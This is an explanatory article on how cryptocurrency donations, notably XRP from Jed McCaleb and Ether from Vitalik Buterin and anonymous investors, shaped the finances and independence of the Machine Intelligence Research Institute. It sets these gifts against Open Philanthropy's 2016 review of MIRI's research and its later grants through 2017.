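# Cryptocurrency donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and its independence from Open Philanthropy

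## MIRI, its funders and what financial independence means

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) smarter than people. For much of its history it did mathematical research on AI alignment, the problem of building such AI systems so that they reliably pursue goals that are good for humans. Since about 2023 it has mainly argued in public for halting the race to build such systems. In 2017 and 2021 MIRI received large gifts in cryptocurrency, including Ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum network, from Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin. Over the same years its largest institutional funder, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, repeatedly revised how much it would give.

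Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He first meant to speed up AI development but came to think that a machine more capable than its makers might be a disaster. Open Philanthropy, explaining a 2016 grant, recounted that for several years the institute mostly wrote about the problem for the public and co-hosted a conference, the Singularity Summit. The institute took its present name in 2013 and turned to full-time technical research. In a fundraising appeal, however, MIRI (2025) described technical research as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022. By Open Philanthropy's account, the research programme was only about four years old when the first large cryptocurrency gifts came.

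MIRI has never been a big organisation. It spent $1.65 million in 2015 and between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024. Spending peaked in 2020, when the team was at its largest. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is MIRI's name for mathematical research on how an ideal reasoning agent should form beliefs, make decisions and reason about itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, used chess to explain the purpose of this research. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and replies. The tree is far too large for anyone to build that player, but the description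 helped programmers understand what their shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of idealised description for general intelligence before anyone built a generally intelligent machine.

One of the gaps they listed concerns mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or calculated. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrated it with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Someone who hasn't computed the digit would sensibly put the chance at one in ten. Ordinary probability theory rules that answer out. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A:

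Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B)

If the digit of pi is a 7, then the claim that it is a 7 is a truth of arithmetic, which follows from anything, including "1 + 1 = 2". So the claim has to be as certain as 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument makes the claim's denial certain, and the claim has probability zero. Probability theory therefore allows doubt about a coin toss but not about an unfinished calculation, which is strange, because unfinished calculations are most of what a real reasoner has to work with.

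Garrabrant and his co-authors, all at MIRI, offered a partial solution that works like a stock market. Each share pays $1 if a given mathematical claim is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner sets a price for each share, which is also the probability it assigns to the claim, so 50 cents means 50 per cent. Traders may buy and sell at those prices. The solution requires that no trader with a reasonably fast (polynomial-time) method and a limit on its losses can make unlimited profits.

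Suppose the reasoner kept pricing every claim of the form "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 50 cents. A trader could sell a share for each n, collect 50 cents every time and pay out $1 about one time in ten, gaining an average of 40 cents a share forever. Prices that pass the test must therefore settle near 10 cents, assuming that no fast method predicts the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can generate such prices. They conceded that the program wastes its resources and that its guarantees may take an extremely long time to take effect. They called the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

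MIRI hoped the result would contribute indirectly to AI safety. Its announcement, *New paper* (2016), gave the example of an AI that learns what a person wants by watching them play chess. If the person blunders and loses, the AI should not conclude that they wanted to lose. It needs a model of a mind that hasn't worked out all the consequences of what it knows, which standard probability theory doesn't provide.

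Few funders would naturally pay for this research. Companies get no product from it. Science agencies rely on reviewers from an established field, but Soares and Fallenstein had deliberately chosen "uncrowded" problems, where little research was under way and which ordinary AI research might never solve. When Open Philanthropy commissioned outside reviews of MIRI's work, it had so much trouble finding people with the right background for one paper that only one external reviewer read it. Open Philanthropy expected MIRI to get less money from traditional sources than most research it could support. It counted this as a reason to give, since hardly anyone else would be funding the work if it proved valuable.

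Even within AI safety, large funders seem to have moved away from agent foundations. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a grantmaker's note about a grant to an AI safety research organisation, mentions this trend, but this is one person's passing remark rather than a count of grants.

### The funders

Open Philanthropy is the grantmaker through which Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away most of their money. It began as a partnership between their foundation, Good Ventures, and the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and reported that it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It made its large grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2020.

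Open Philanthropy investigates and recommends grants, and Good Ventures funds most of the grants that result. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna from Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy. Whether a grantee receives the couple's money therefore depends largely on the opinion of a few programme officers at Open Philanthropy.

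The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a grant programme funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype. Tallinn has also given to MIRI under his own name. In 2025 SFF offered MIRI $1.6 million if other donors matched it dollar for dollar.

Individuals have also funded MIRI. Brian and Sabine Atkins, a couple, paid for its founding in 2000, and it has since had thousands of donors. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* names or describes twelve who have given at least $500,000 each. They include Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and the foundation of the investor Peter Thiel. Although MIRI has mostly done mathematics, it identifies five of the twelve by their part in cryptocurrency: Buterin, three anonymous Ethereum investors, and Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar systems.

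### Reserves, restrictions and donated cryptocurrency

Reserves are the money an organisation holds, and runway is how long they would last at the current rate of spending if no new money came in. In 2016 MIRI held between $2.4 million and $2.6 million on a budget of roughly $2 million a year, a runway of 14 to 16 months. At the end of 2025 it expected to hold $10 million, before counting new donations, against a projected budget of $8 million for 2026. That gave it a runway of 15 months, about the same as in 2016, although its budget was about four times as large.

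Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, told Open Philanthropy in 2016 that he would put no additional time into fundraising if MIRI had $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves. MIRI was still aiming for two years of reserves in 2025.

A charity may spend a restricted gift only at certain times or for certain purposes, so it is less useful than a general-support grant, which can go on anything within the charity's mission. MIRI has received both kinds from Good Ventures. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* records $500,000 in August 2016 that MIRI could use as it liked. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* records $150,000 in June 2018 for one project, which paid stipends to programmers who were considering a move into AI safety. Under a matching offer such as SFF's, the charity receives the money only if other people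 give.

Donors give cryptocurrency to a charity by transferring it to the charity's wallet, an account that holds the keys to the coins. The charity can sell the coins for ordinary money immediately or keep them. If it keeps them, its reserves rise and fall with the market while its salaries stay in dollars. The paperwork is modest. Under US Internal Revenue Service rules, the charity reports a noncash contribution on its annual return. If the donor claims a deduction of more than $5,000, the charity generally signs a form to acknowledge receipt, but its signature doesn't endorse the donor's valuation. If the charity sells the coins within three years, it files another form and sends the donor a copy.

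US donors have a strong tax reason to give coins directly rather than sell them and donate the cash. The IRS treats virtual currency as property. Under its guidance for transactions before 2025, which covers the gifts of 2017 and 2021, a donor who gives coins to a charity recognises no gain on them, and a donor who has held them for more than a year can generally deduct their full market value. The IRS's *Frequently asked questions on digital asset transactions*, which apply from 2025, keep the full deduction and state that a deduction above $5,000 requires a qualified appraisal.

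A donor who bought Ether for $10,000 and now holds $1 million of it has a gain of $990,000 if she sells before donating. At a tax rate of 20 per cent, she owes $198,000 and has $802,000 left to give. If she gives the Ether directly, the charity receives the whole $1 million and generally owes no tax when it sells. She can also deduct $1 million, subject to yearly limits that depend on her income. If she has held the Ether for a year or less, she can deduct only the lower of the purchase price and the market value, here $10,000.

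The tax advantage of donating cryptocurrency grows with the donor's gain. It is largest just after a steep rise in price, when holders also feel richest, so these gifts are likely to come in bursts. It is unknown how much the tax rule influenced MIRI's donors, since several are anonymous and the rule only matters to people who pay US tax.

### Four measures of independence

For MIRI, financial independence means being able to continue its work, or change course, after a given funder declines to support it. A charity's independence depends on that funder's share of its budget, how long it could operate without that funder, the restrictions on the gifts it holds, and how closely its other donors' wealth rises and falls together.

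Suppose a charity spends $6 million a year, takes in the same amount, gets half of it from one funder and holds $9 million in reserves. If all income stops, the reserves last 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5 years, or 18 months. If only the big funder leaves, $3 million a year still comes in, and the reserves can cover the other $3 million for three years. If a charity has reserves R and a balanced annual budget B, and one funder supplies a share s of that budget, the reserves last R ÷ (s × B) years after that funder leaves. Halving the funder's share therefore has the same effect as doubling the reserves. If the big funder had supplied a quarter of the budget, the same $9 million would have lasted six years.

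Restrictions on how reserves can be spent reduce these figures. If $3 million of the reserves can go only to a project that the charity would like to drop, it has $6 million for everything else, which lasts two years instead of three. Restrictions matter most to a charity that wants to change course, because restricted money usually pays for the old plan.

Correlation is easier to miss. Suppose the remaining donors all hold Ether, and its price halves in the year the big funder leaves. If their gifts fall in proportion, they give $1.5 million instead of $3 million, the yearly gap is $4.5 million, and the $9 million in reserves lasts two years. If the charity had also kept $3 million of its reserves in Ether, it would have $7.5 million left, enough for 20 months, which is only slightly longer than the original reserves would last if every donor left at once.

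A large funder's opinion can influence many donors at once, just as prices can. Open Philanthropy published its 2016 assessment of MIRI at unusual length partly because it expected other donors to want to read it. A large funder's public doubts may therefore cost a charity more than that funder's own donation. Donors who made their money in Ethereum and had their own opinion of MIRI would have been some protection against this, even though they all depended on the same market.

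These measures have to establish whether the cryptocurrency gifts made possible MIRI's agent foundations research, its later change of strategy, both, or neither. Showing that MIRI had the money when it did the work isn't enough. If Open Philanthropy or someone else would have paid for the same work anyway, the gifts improved MIRI's finances but didn't make it more independent.

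## Before 2017: small donors, an early XRP gift and Open Philanthropy's doubts

For most of its first sixteen years, MIRI relied on gifts from individuals. Peter Thiel matched other people's donations up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06. Five years later, Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans, an entrepreneur who later chaired MIRI's board, matched up to $125,000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. These sums were small enough that a single theft could do real damage, and in 2009 the institute discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803. It recovered only part of the money.

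The table uses figures from MIRI's tax returns, as compiled by the website Siviq in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Net assets are what MIRI owned minus what it owed. The last column divides net assets by that year's spending to show roughly how long they would have lasted at that rate.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) | Months of spending covered |
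|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 8 |
| 2011 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 5 |
| 2012 | 1.63 | 1.31 | 0.75 | 7 |
| 2013 | 1.72 | 0.70 | 1.78 | 30 |
| 2014 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 2.19 | 28 |
| 2015 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 2.26 | 16 |
| 2016 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 3.10 | 21 |

MIRI's finances before 2013 are hard to compare with those of later years because it also sold tickets to the Singularity Summit and, in 2012, incubated a separate charity that taught rationality. By 2013 it had sold the conference and spun off the charity, and its spending fell by almost half.

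MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) breaks down donations from March 2013 to February 2014. Jed McCaleb gave $525,000 in XRP, the currency of the Ripple payment network. Thiel gave $250,000 and Tallinn $100,000. All other donors, including employers who matched their staff's gifts, contributed $690,000. MIRI had started applying for grants in late 2013 but had not yet received any. The Thiel Foundation gave another $250,000 in 2014, about a fifth of that year's $1.24 million in contributions.

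MIRI could have survived the loss of any one of these donors. At the end of 2014 it had $1.5 million in unrestricted net assets, enough to replace the $250,000 a year from Thiel's foundation for six years if its other donors had kept giving.

MIRI's many smaller donors had a lot in common. MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first found it. Of the 35 or so who answered, 21 had found it through Yudkowsky's posts on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and another four through his Harry Potter fan fiction. MIRI found it very hard to win donors who hadn't already spent a long time with these ideas. Although it didn't depend on one person's fortune, many of its supporters belonged to the same small community, so a respected critic could reach a large share of them at once.

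In the summer of 2015 MIRI asked that community how big it should be. Soares (2015), the new executive director, published five funding targets and described what MIRI would do at each. With $250,000 it could add one to three researchers, with $500,000 it could build a team of ten, and with $1.5 million it could recruit as fast as was sustainable. The last target, $6 million, would pay for a second research team with a different approach. The drive raised $631,957 from 263 people, an average of about $2,400 each. It was MIRI's biggest fundraiser up to that point, and it passed the second target but reached less than half of the third.

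### Jed McCaleb's XRP

McCaleb's gift followed a request for advice from Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, who had decided in late 2013 to accept XRP as well as bitcoin. McCaleb replied that he had already been thinking of donating some. Muehlhauser told the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk that he hadn't known McCaleb was a fan of MIRI's research (*Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*).

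XRP is used to pay for transactions on the Ripple network, and at the time it was the second most valuable cryptocurrency, after bitcoin. When MIRI (2014) announced the gift that January, it described the XRP as the largest single donation in its history, if valued at the exchange rate when it arrived. *MIRI's Winter 2013 Matching Challenge* (2013), the appeal MIRI was running around that time, pointed out to potential donors that the prices of bitcoin and XRP had recently jumped.

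MIRI judged that it now had more XRP than made sense in a diversified portfolio, so it offered to sell some to its supporters. Muehlhauser told CoinDesk that MIRI was also converting some into dollars and bitcoin but keeping "a significant chunk" as an investment.

By 27 March 2014 MIRI had sold about a quarter of its XRP for about $227,000, roughly 70 per cent more than that share of McCaleb's gift had been worth when it arrived (about $131,000). If MIRI had sold all its XRP at that price, it would have received about $900,000.

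MIRI probably got less. It doesn't seem to have published a final figure, and its 2014 tax return gives only a combined total of $871,600 for everything it sold, $129,329 less than the recorded cost. That total must include other investments, because the recorded cost, about $1 million, is well above the value of all the XRP McCaleb gave. But MIRI made about $97,000 on its investments outside cryptocurrency that year, so the loss probably came from cryptocurrency. The early sales seem to have gone well and some of the later ones badly.

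MIRI appears to have sold nearly all of the XRP within about a year. The balance-sheet line that most likely contained it, "other securities", fell from $512,105 at the start of 2014 to $13,996 at the end. MIRI also received smaller cryptocurrency gifts that year. McCaleb gave about $105,000 more in XRP, which MIRI also sold. He launched a new currency, Stellar, during MIRI's summer fundraiser, and more than 3,000 account holders donated over 850,000 units of it, according to MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014). MIRI left the Stellar donations out of the fundraiser's total because the currency's price was so unstable.

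McCaleb's first gift equalled about nine months of MIRI's 2013 spending. MIRI had said that the gift and its winter fundraiser together should let it begin hiring a full-time research team, and in April 2014 it hired Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares. In MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), Muehlhauser wrote that McCaleb's donation had let the research programme "jump forward more quickly" than he had planned. By early 2015 MIRI had four full-time technical researchers, up from one.

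Muehlhauser's account supports only the claim that the XRP brought forward research that MIRI already intended to do and that no funder had forbidden. Money also soon stopped being the main obstacle. He blamed the programme's slower than planned growth in 2014 mostly on a shortage of staff to run recruitment.

### Open Philanthropy's 2016 review

Open Philanthropy was already familiar with MIRI when it considered giving it a grant. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who became Open Philanthropy's executive director, published a critique of MIRI in 2012. He and MIRI's leaders had three more public exchanges by February 2014. In 2016, his staff examined MIRI's research.

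They asked MIRI for five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. They also asked it to favour work by newer staff, because they wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute.

Four of the five dealt with logical uncertainty, or doubt about unproved mathematical claims. They were a draft by Vadim Kosoy called "Optimal Predictors", two papers led by Scott Garrabrant ("Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays"), and the result on logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. The fifth, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about how a computer system could reason reliably about computations like its own.

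Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four papers. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. The advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

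Logical induction, which MIRI thought was its best recent work, had no outside review. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential while the reviews were being arranged. Dewey and Christiano saw a presentation of it and wrote their own assessments.

The reviewers generally found the progress technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was an exception, and its reviewer thought that relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Opinions of Kosoy's draft varied widely. Summarizing the advisers' discussion, Open Philanthropy said the total output it had reviewed was about what one might expect from an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

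MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, which would be a great deal for one student's work, but this comparison is a limited measure of its output. It covers five items chosen partly to show what newer staff could do, and MIRI reported 14 technical papers for 2015 alone, according to its tax return on Siviq. Still, MIRI itself had put the five forward as noteworthy, so the rest of its recent output was unlikely to change the advisers' minds.

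The doubts about relevance were more serious for MIRI because better papers wouldn't have answered them. The advisers generally didn't believe that solving the problems in the agent foundations agenda was crucial to reducing the risks of advanced AI. Some thought solutions would help but be hard to find. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

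Open Philanthropy called its view of the agenda's relevance "particularly tentative". Some advisers thought versions of MIRI's approach could be very valuable if pursued well. Christiano, who had thought about these problems the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

### Why Open Philanthropy gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year, probably for two years. That would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for another four to six full-time researchers. It instead gave $500,000 for one year because it had doubts about the research.

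Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving anything had little to do with the papers. It credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention. MIRI had also helped to start other organisations that Open Philanthropy now funded. Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI deserved some payment for the great deal of time its staff had spent on the review.

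Open Philanthropy also thought a grant would probably bring more people into AI safety without taking them away from places where they would do more good. MIRI was unusually pessimistic about standard approaches to safety, and Open Philanthropy wanted someone in the field to work out how those approaches could fail.

But Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" way of communicating had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid of being associated with it. It also worried that MIRI had little contact with universities and, apart from one recent hire, almost no practical experience with machine learning.

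Open Philanthropy had so many conflicting considerations that it thought it could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI", which was close to what it expected to give stronger academic researchers in the field. Open Philanthropy was therefore using the size of the grant partly to tell other donors that MIRI was worth supporting but not funding in full.

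Open Philanthropy saw a strong chance of renewing the grant after a year, but it was unlikely to keep doing so two or three years later unless it saw a stronger case that the research was valuable. It would probably need a more convincing and more easily checked argument for the research's relevance, impressive results from MIRI's new machine-learning programme, or some other new benefit from MIRI's work.

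These conditions gave MIRI a financial reason to move towards machine learning, even though it could spend the $500,000 as it liked. MIRI had announced the new programme in May 2016, before the grant, so the warning encouraged a change that was already under way. Open Philanthropy reconsidered before two years had passed, renewing and enlarging its support in October 2017.

### MIRI's reply

In MIRI (2016), the institute's announcement of the grant, Soares described the reviews as generally negative and most of the criticisms as reasonable. He either agreed with them or thought resolving the disagreement would take a longer conversation. He also noted that the grant was MIRI's largest so far and its second-largest single contribution. The largest contribution was presumably McCaleb's XRP, which would mean that a single cryptocurrency holder had already given MIRI slightly more than Open Philanthropy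 did after months of study.

Soares's main counter-argument was logical induction. The outside reviewers had thought Garrabrant's two papers unimportant and their line of research unlikely to be productive. Soares pointed out that both papers had led directly to logical induction, which he considered a much more significant result. If the reviewers couldn't foresee this, he suggested, either MIRI had explained its work badly or the papers' importance was inherently hard to judge. This is a fair answer on progress, but it does less to address the advisers' doubts about relevance, since a better theory of logical uncertainty might not make neural networks any safer.

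Before the reviews came in, MIRI told Open Philanthropy that reviewers were relatively unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. It said this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. Soares had low confidence in his detailed predictions, but the reviews mostly matched them.

If MIRI was right, the bad reviews were weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that MIRI has made substantial progress. They expect reviewers to be unimpressed 80 per cent of the time if it has and 95 per cent of the time if it hasn't. After unimpressed reviews, the chance that MIRI has made substantial progress is:

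(0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46

The reviews have moved them only from 50 per cent to 46 per cent.

But a research group making no progress could make the same prediction, and it would come true. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper also counts against the strongest version of MIRI's argument, because it impressed an outside reviewer who had no long conversations with MIRI. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the prediction but saw no compelling alternative way to judge progress beyond the long conversations it was already having.

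The disagreement creates a practical problem for a charity that wants to do this kind of research, even if the charity is right. A grantmaker that relies on expert review will tend to underfund work that experts can't quickly assess. A rich individual who already likes the work, as McCaleb did, can give without such a review, but then no one checks whether he is wrong.

### MIRI's finances in 2016

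MIRI had about $2.5 million in reserves when Open Philanthropy investigated it. MIRI expected to spend $1.8 million to $2 million in 2016 and to receive $1.6 million to $2 million without Open Philanthropy's help. It was roughly breaking even but couldn't grow much without drawing on its reserves. Donors had also restricted how it could use about $427,000 of the $2.26 million in net assets it held at the end of 2015.

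Open Philanthropy's $500,000 grant made up 20 to 24 per cent of MIRI's expected income. A $1.5 million grant would have made up 43 to 48 per cent. MIRI would have hired more researchers with the larger grant, but the money would have been much harder to replace. Its $2.5 million in reserves could have covered the loss of $500,000 a year for five years, but the loss of $1.5 million a year for only 20 months. Open Philanthropy's refusal to give the larger amount therefore kept MIRI smaller and, as a side effect, more independent.

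MIRI still planned to double its research team again. It was counting on the grant, on a recent $300,000 donation from Blake Borgeson, and on continued support from its other donors.

According to Open Philanthropy, Soares wanted $3 million to $4 million a year, plus two years of reserves. The annual funding would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. MIRI would put any money beyond the annual funding and reserves into prizes for solving open problems in AI safety, and it hoped to spend $5 million on these prizes.

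A grant of $1.5 million a year would have brought MIRI's expected income to between $3.1 million and $3.5 million, enough for the lower end of the budget Soares wanted but not for the reserves. He wanted two years of spending in reserve, which at that budget comes to between $6 million and $8 million, and MIRI had about $2.5 million. It was therefore short by roughly $3.5 million to $5.5 million in reserves and, before counting Open Philanthropy's grant, by at least $1 million a year in income.

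## 2017: the first large cryptocurrency gifts

On 30 May 2017 an anonymous Ethereum investor gave MIRI $1.01 million in Ether. In *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017), MIRI called the donation a surprise and the largest it had ever received. It was about twice what Open Philanthropy had given MIRI in 2016 and equalled nearly six months of MIRI's spending in 2017.

Open Philanthropy had not yet renewed its grant. It had thought there was a strong chance it would do so after a year, so MIRI could reasonably expect more money, but Open Philanthropy had not promised a renewal or named an amount. If it had declined to renew that summer, the investor's gift could have replaced its $500,000 a year for two years.

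MIRI has given two incompatible accounts of who this investor was. Its list of largest contributors includes one anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2018 and 2021, and a different one who gave in 2017. But MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) states that the donor of that year's largest gift also gave the $1.01 million in Ether in 2017.

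MIRI announced the $1.01 million gift in July 2017 and counted it in that year's fundraising. For 2018, MIRI reported only $208,943 in noncash gifts on its tax return, according to Siviq, so a second Ether gift of that size that year is unlikely unless MIRI recorded it as cash. It is still unclear whether the 2017 and 2021 donors were the same person. If they were, MIRI has had two large anonymous Ethereum donors rather than three, and has relied more heavily on one of them.

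### Changes to the research team

MIRI announced the gift on 4 July along with staff changes. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reports that Marcello Herreshoff, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski had joined as full-time researchers. Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor had left, and MIRI's research priorities had shifted as a result. The gift probably didn't cause the hiring, because MIRI announced the new researchers only five weeks after the money arrived.

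LaVictoire and Taylor had written MIRI's 2016 machine-learning agenda with two others. Open Philanthropy had said that impressive results from that programme were one thing that might persuade it to keep funding MIRI. Their departures made such results less likely.

By December MIRI was working mostly on decision theory and on other problems that arise because a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. Scott Garrabrant divided this work into four problems:

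- how an agent should make decisions when it is part of the environment those decisions affect
- how it should model a world that contains it
- how to stop parts of an AI system from pursuing goals of their own
- how a person can safely hand a task to an AI system, or an AI system to its successor

Most of the machine-learning agenda now came under the problem of handing over tasks safely.

### Open Philanthropy's larger grant

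In October Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years for general support, or $1.25 million a year. The annual amount was two and a half times the previous rate, and the increase came sooner than Open Philanthropy had expected.

The main reason was one very favourable review of logical induction, MIRI's method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes the reviewer, without giving a name, as a machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety. The machine-learning field generally and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered this person outstanding. Open Philanthropy had never before found anyone similarly qualified who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

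Most of the advisers were still unconvinced. Open Philanthropy wrote that, on balance, their opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. However, it had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

A funder can reasonably pay for research that it expects to fail. Suppose it thinks a research programme has a 1 per cent chance of being worth $200 million and is otherwise worth nothing. The expected value is $2 million. If one good review raises the chance to 2 per cent, the expected value doubles to $4 million, although the funder still thinks failure is 98 per cent likely.

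The weakness of this reasoning is that a funder who consults enough experts will probably find an enthusiast for almost anything. Open Philanthropy had consulted about a dozen reviewers and advisers in 2016, and it doesn't explain how it found this reviewer. It did say that it wouldn't generally make a comparable grant to a research group because of one such review, but that it gave this one weight because it already valued MIRI's thoughtfulness about AI risk, its unusual perspective and its history in the field.

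Open Philanthropy's other reason for the increase was that a large grant to MIRI would stand out less than before. In 2016 it had made few grants in AI safety and worried that a large one to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement, but by late 2017 it had made several more. Some of the increase therefore came from a change in Open Philanthropy's own portfolio and was unrelated to the quality of MIRI's work.

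Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that $1.25 million was half of what MIRI had conservatively estimated it could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. The increase was conditional on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding so that the organisation wouldn't become too dependent on it.

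MIRI could probably have met this condition without cryptocurrency. About $1.78 million of the $2.28 million it received in contributions in 2016 came from donors other than Open Philanthropy. But Open Philanthropy was open to giving more if MIRI could spend it well and other donors still provided at least half of the total. If those donors gave $2 million a year, Open Philanthropy could give up to $2 million under this rule. A large cryptocurrency gift could therefore bring in more of Open Philanthropy's money as well as protect MIRI against losing it.

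### The hiring plan

On 1 December MIRI opened its annual fundraiser with plans to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers (MIRI, 2017). It expected its spending to rise from about $1.9 million in 2017 to $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. It had earlier planned to grow slowly to $3–4 million a year and stop at 13 to 17 research staff, but now expected to pass that size quickly.

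MIRI wanted engineers because it was starting new lines of research that involved more experiments, while continuing its work on agent foundations. Engineers were also easier to find than pure researchers who could work with little supervision. MIRI had already hired the engineers Jesse Liptrap, who had worked at Google, and Nick Tarleton, formerly the lead architect at a search startup.

MIRI had previously set its fundraising targets so as to keep a runway of one year. Because it was now larger, it raised this to a year and a half. With its reserves and Open Philanthropy's next instalment, but no other donations, it expected to have about nine months of runway at the start of 2019. At $3.5 million a year, the shortfall comes to:

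(1.5 × $3.5 million) − (0.75 × $3.5 million) ≈ $2.6 million

MIRI assumed that about a third of its donations over the next thirteen months would arrive during the fundraiser. A third of $2.6 million is about $875,000, close to MIRI's middle target of $850,000, which it said would pay for the full two-year plan. The lowest target, $625,000, would pay for the hiring planned for 2018 but probably not for 2019. The highest target, $1.25 million, would allow MIRI to add staff about twice as fast or offer higher salaries.

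The calculation left out large surprise gifts because MIRI thought it "unwise to bank on unpredictable windfalls". MIRI also suggested that its longer runway might make this a good year for long-time supporters to consider funding other projects.

### The December gifts

The fundraiser brought in $2,504,625 from 358 donors, twice the highest target. MIRI reported that 66 per cent of the money came in cryptocurrency, mainly bitcoin and Ether.

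| Source | Amount | In cryptocurrency? |
|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin | $763,970 | Yes |
| Christian Calderon | $367,575 | Yes |
| Match from Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley | $300,000 | Yes |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $100,000 | Not stated |
| Marius van Voorden | $59,251 | Yes |
| 42 donors of $5,000–$50,000 | $631,595 | Not stated |
| 75 donors of $500–$5,000 | $113,556 | Not stated |
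| All others (by subtraction) | $168,678 | Not stated |

Buterin gave his Ether near the end of the month. In a newsletter, MIRI described Calderon and van Voorden as bitcoin investors. Smith and the Crowleys, all professional poker players, matched donations to MIRI and nine other organisations. They matched up to $300,000 for MIRI, whose donors reached that limit within two weeks.

Cryptocurrency made up 66 per cent of the $2,504,625 raised, or about $1.65 million. A handful of people, the three named investors and the poker players, gave $1.49 million (90 per cent) of the December cryptocurrency, even though the fundraiser had hundreds of donors.

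The other 34 per cent, about $850,000, equals MIRI's middle target. Donors who gave ordinary money had raised what MIRI thought it needed for its two-year plan, though some of them may have given because of the match. But the plan also depended on the May gift, which was already in MIRI's reserves, and on Open Philanthropy's grant.

### Cryptocurrency prices and the timing of the gifts

Ether and bitcoin both rose enormously during 2017. These are approximate market prices:

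| Date | Ether | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2017 | $8 | $1,000 |
| 30 May 2017 | $230 | $2,200 |
| 31 December 2017 | $750 | $14,000 |

Bitcoin had come close to $20,000 in the middle of December before falling back.

At these prices, the May donor gave about 4,400 Ether, which had been worth about $35,000 on January 1. Buterin's December gift was about 1,000 Ether, worth roughly $8,000 at the start of the year. To help MIRI nearly as much in January, either donor would have had to give far more coins. As prices rose, US taxpayers who had held their coins for more than a year also had a stronger tax reason to donate them.

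The December gifts might have had nothing to do with prices, since many people give in December and MIRI was running a year-end fundraiser with a match. Neither reason explains the May gift, which came when Ether had risen almost thirtyfold in five months.

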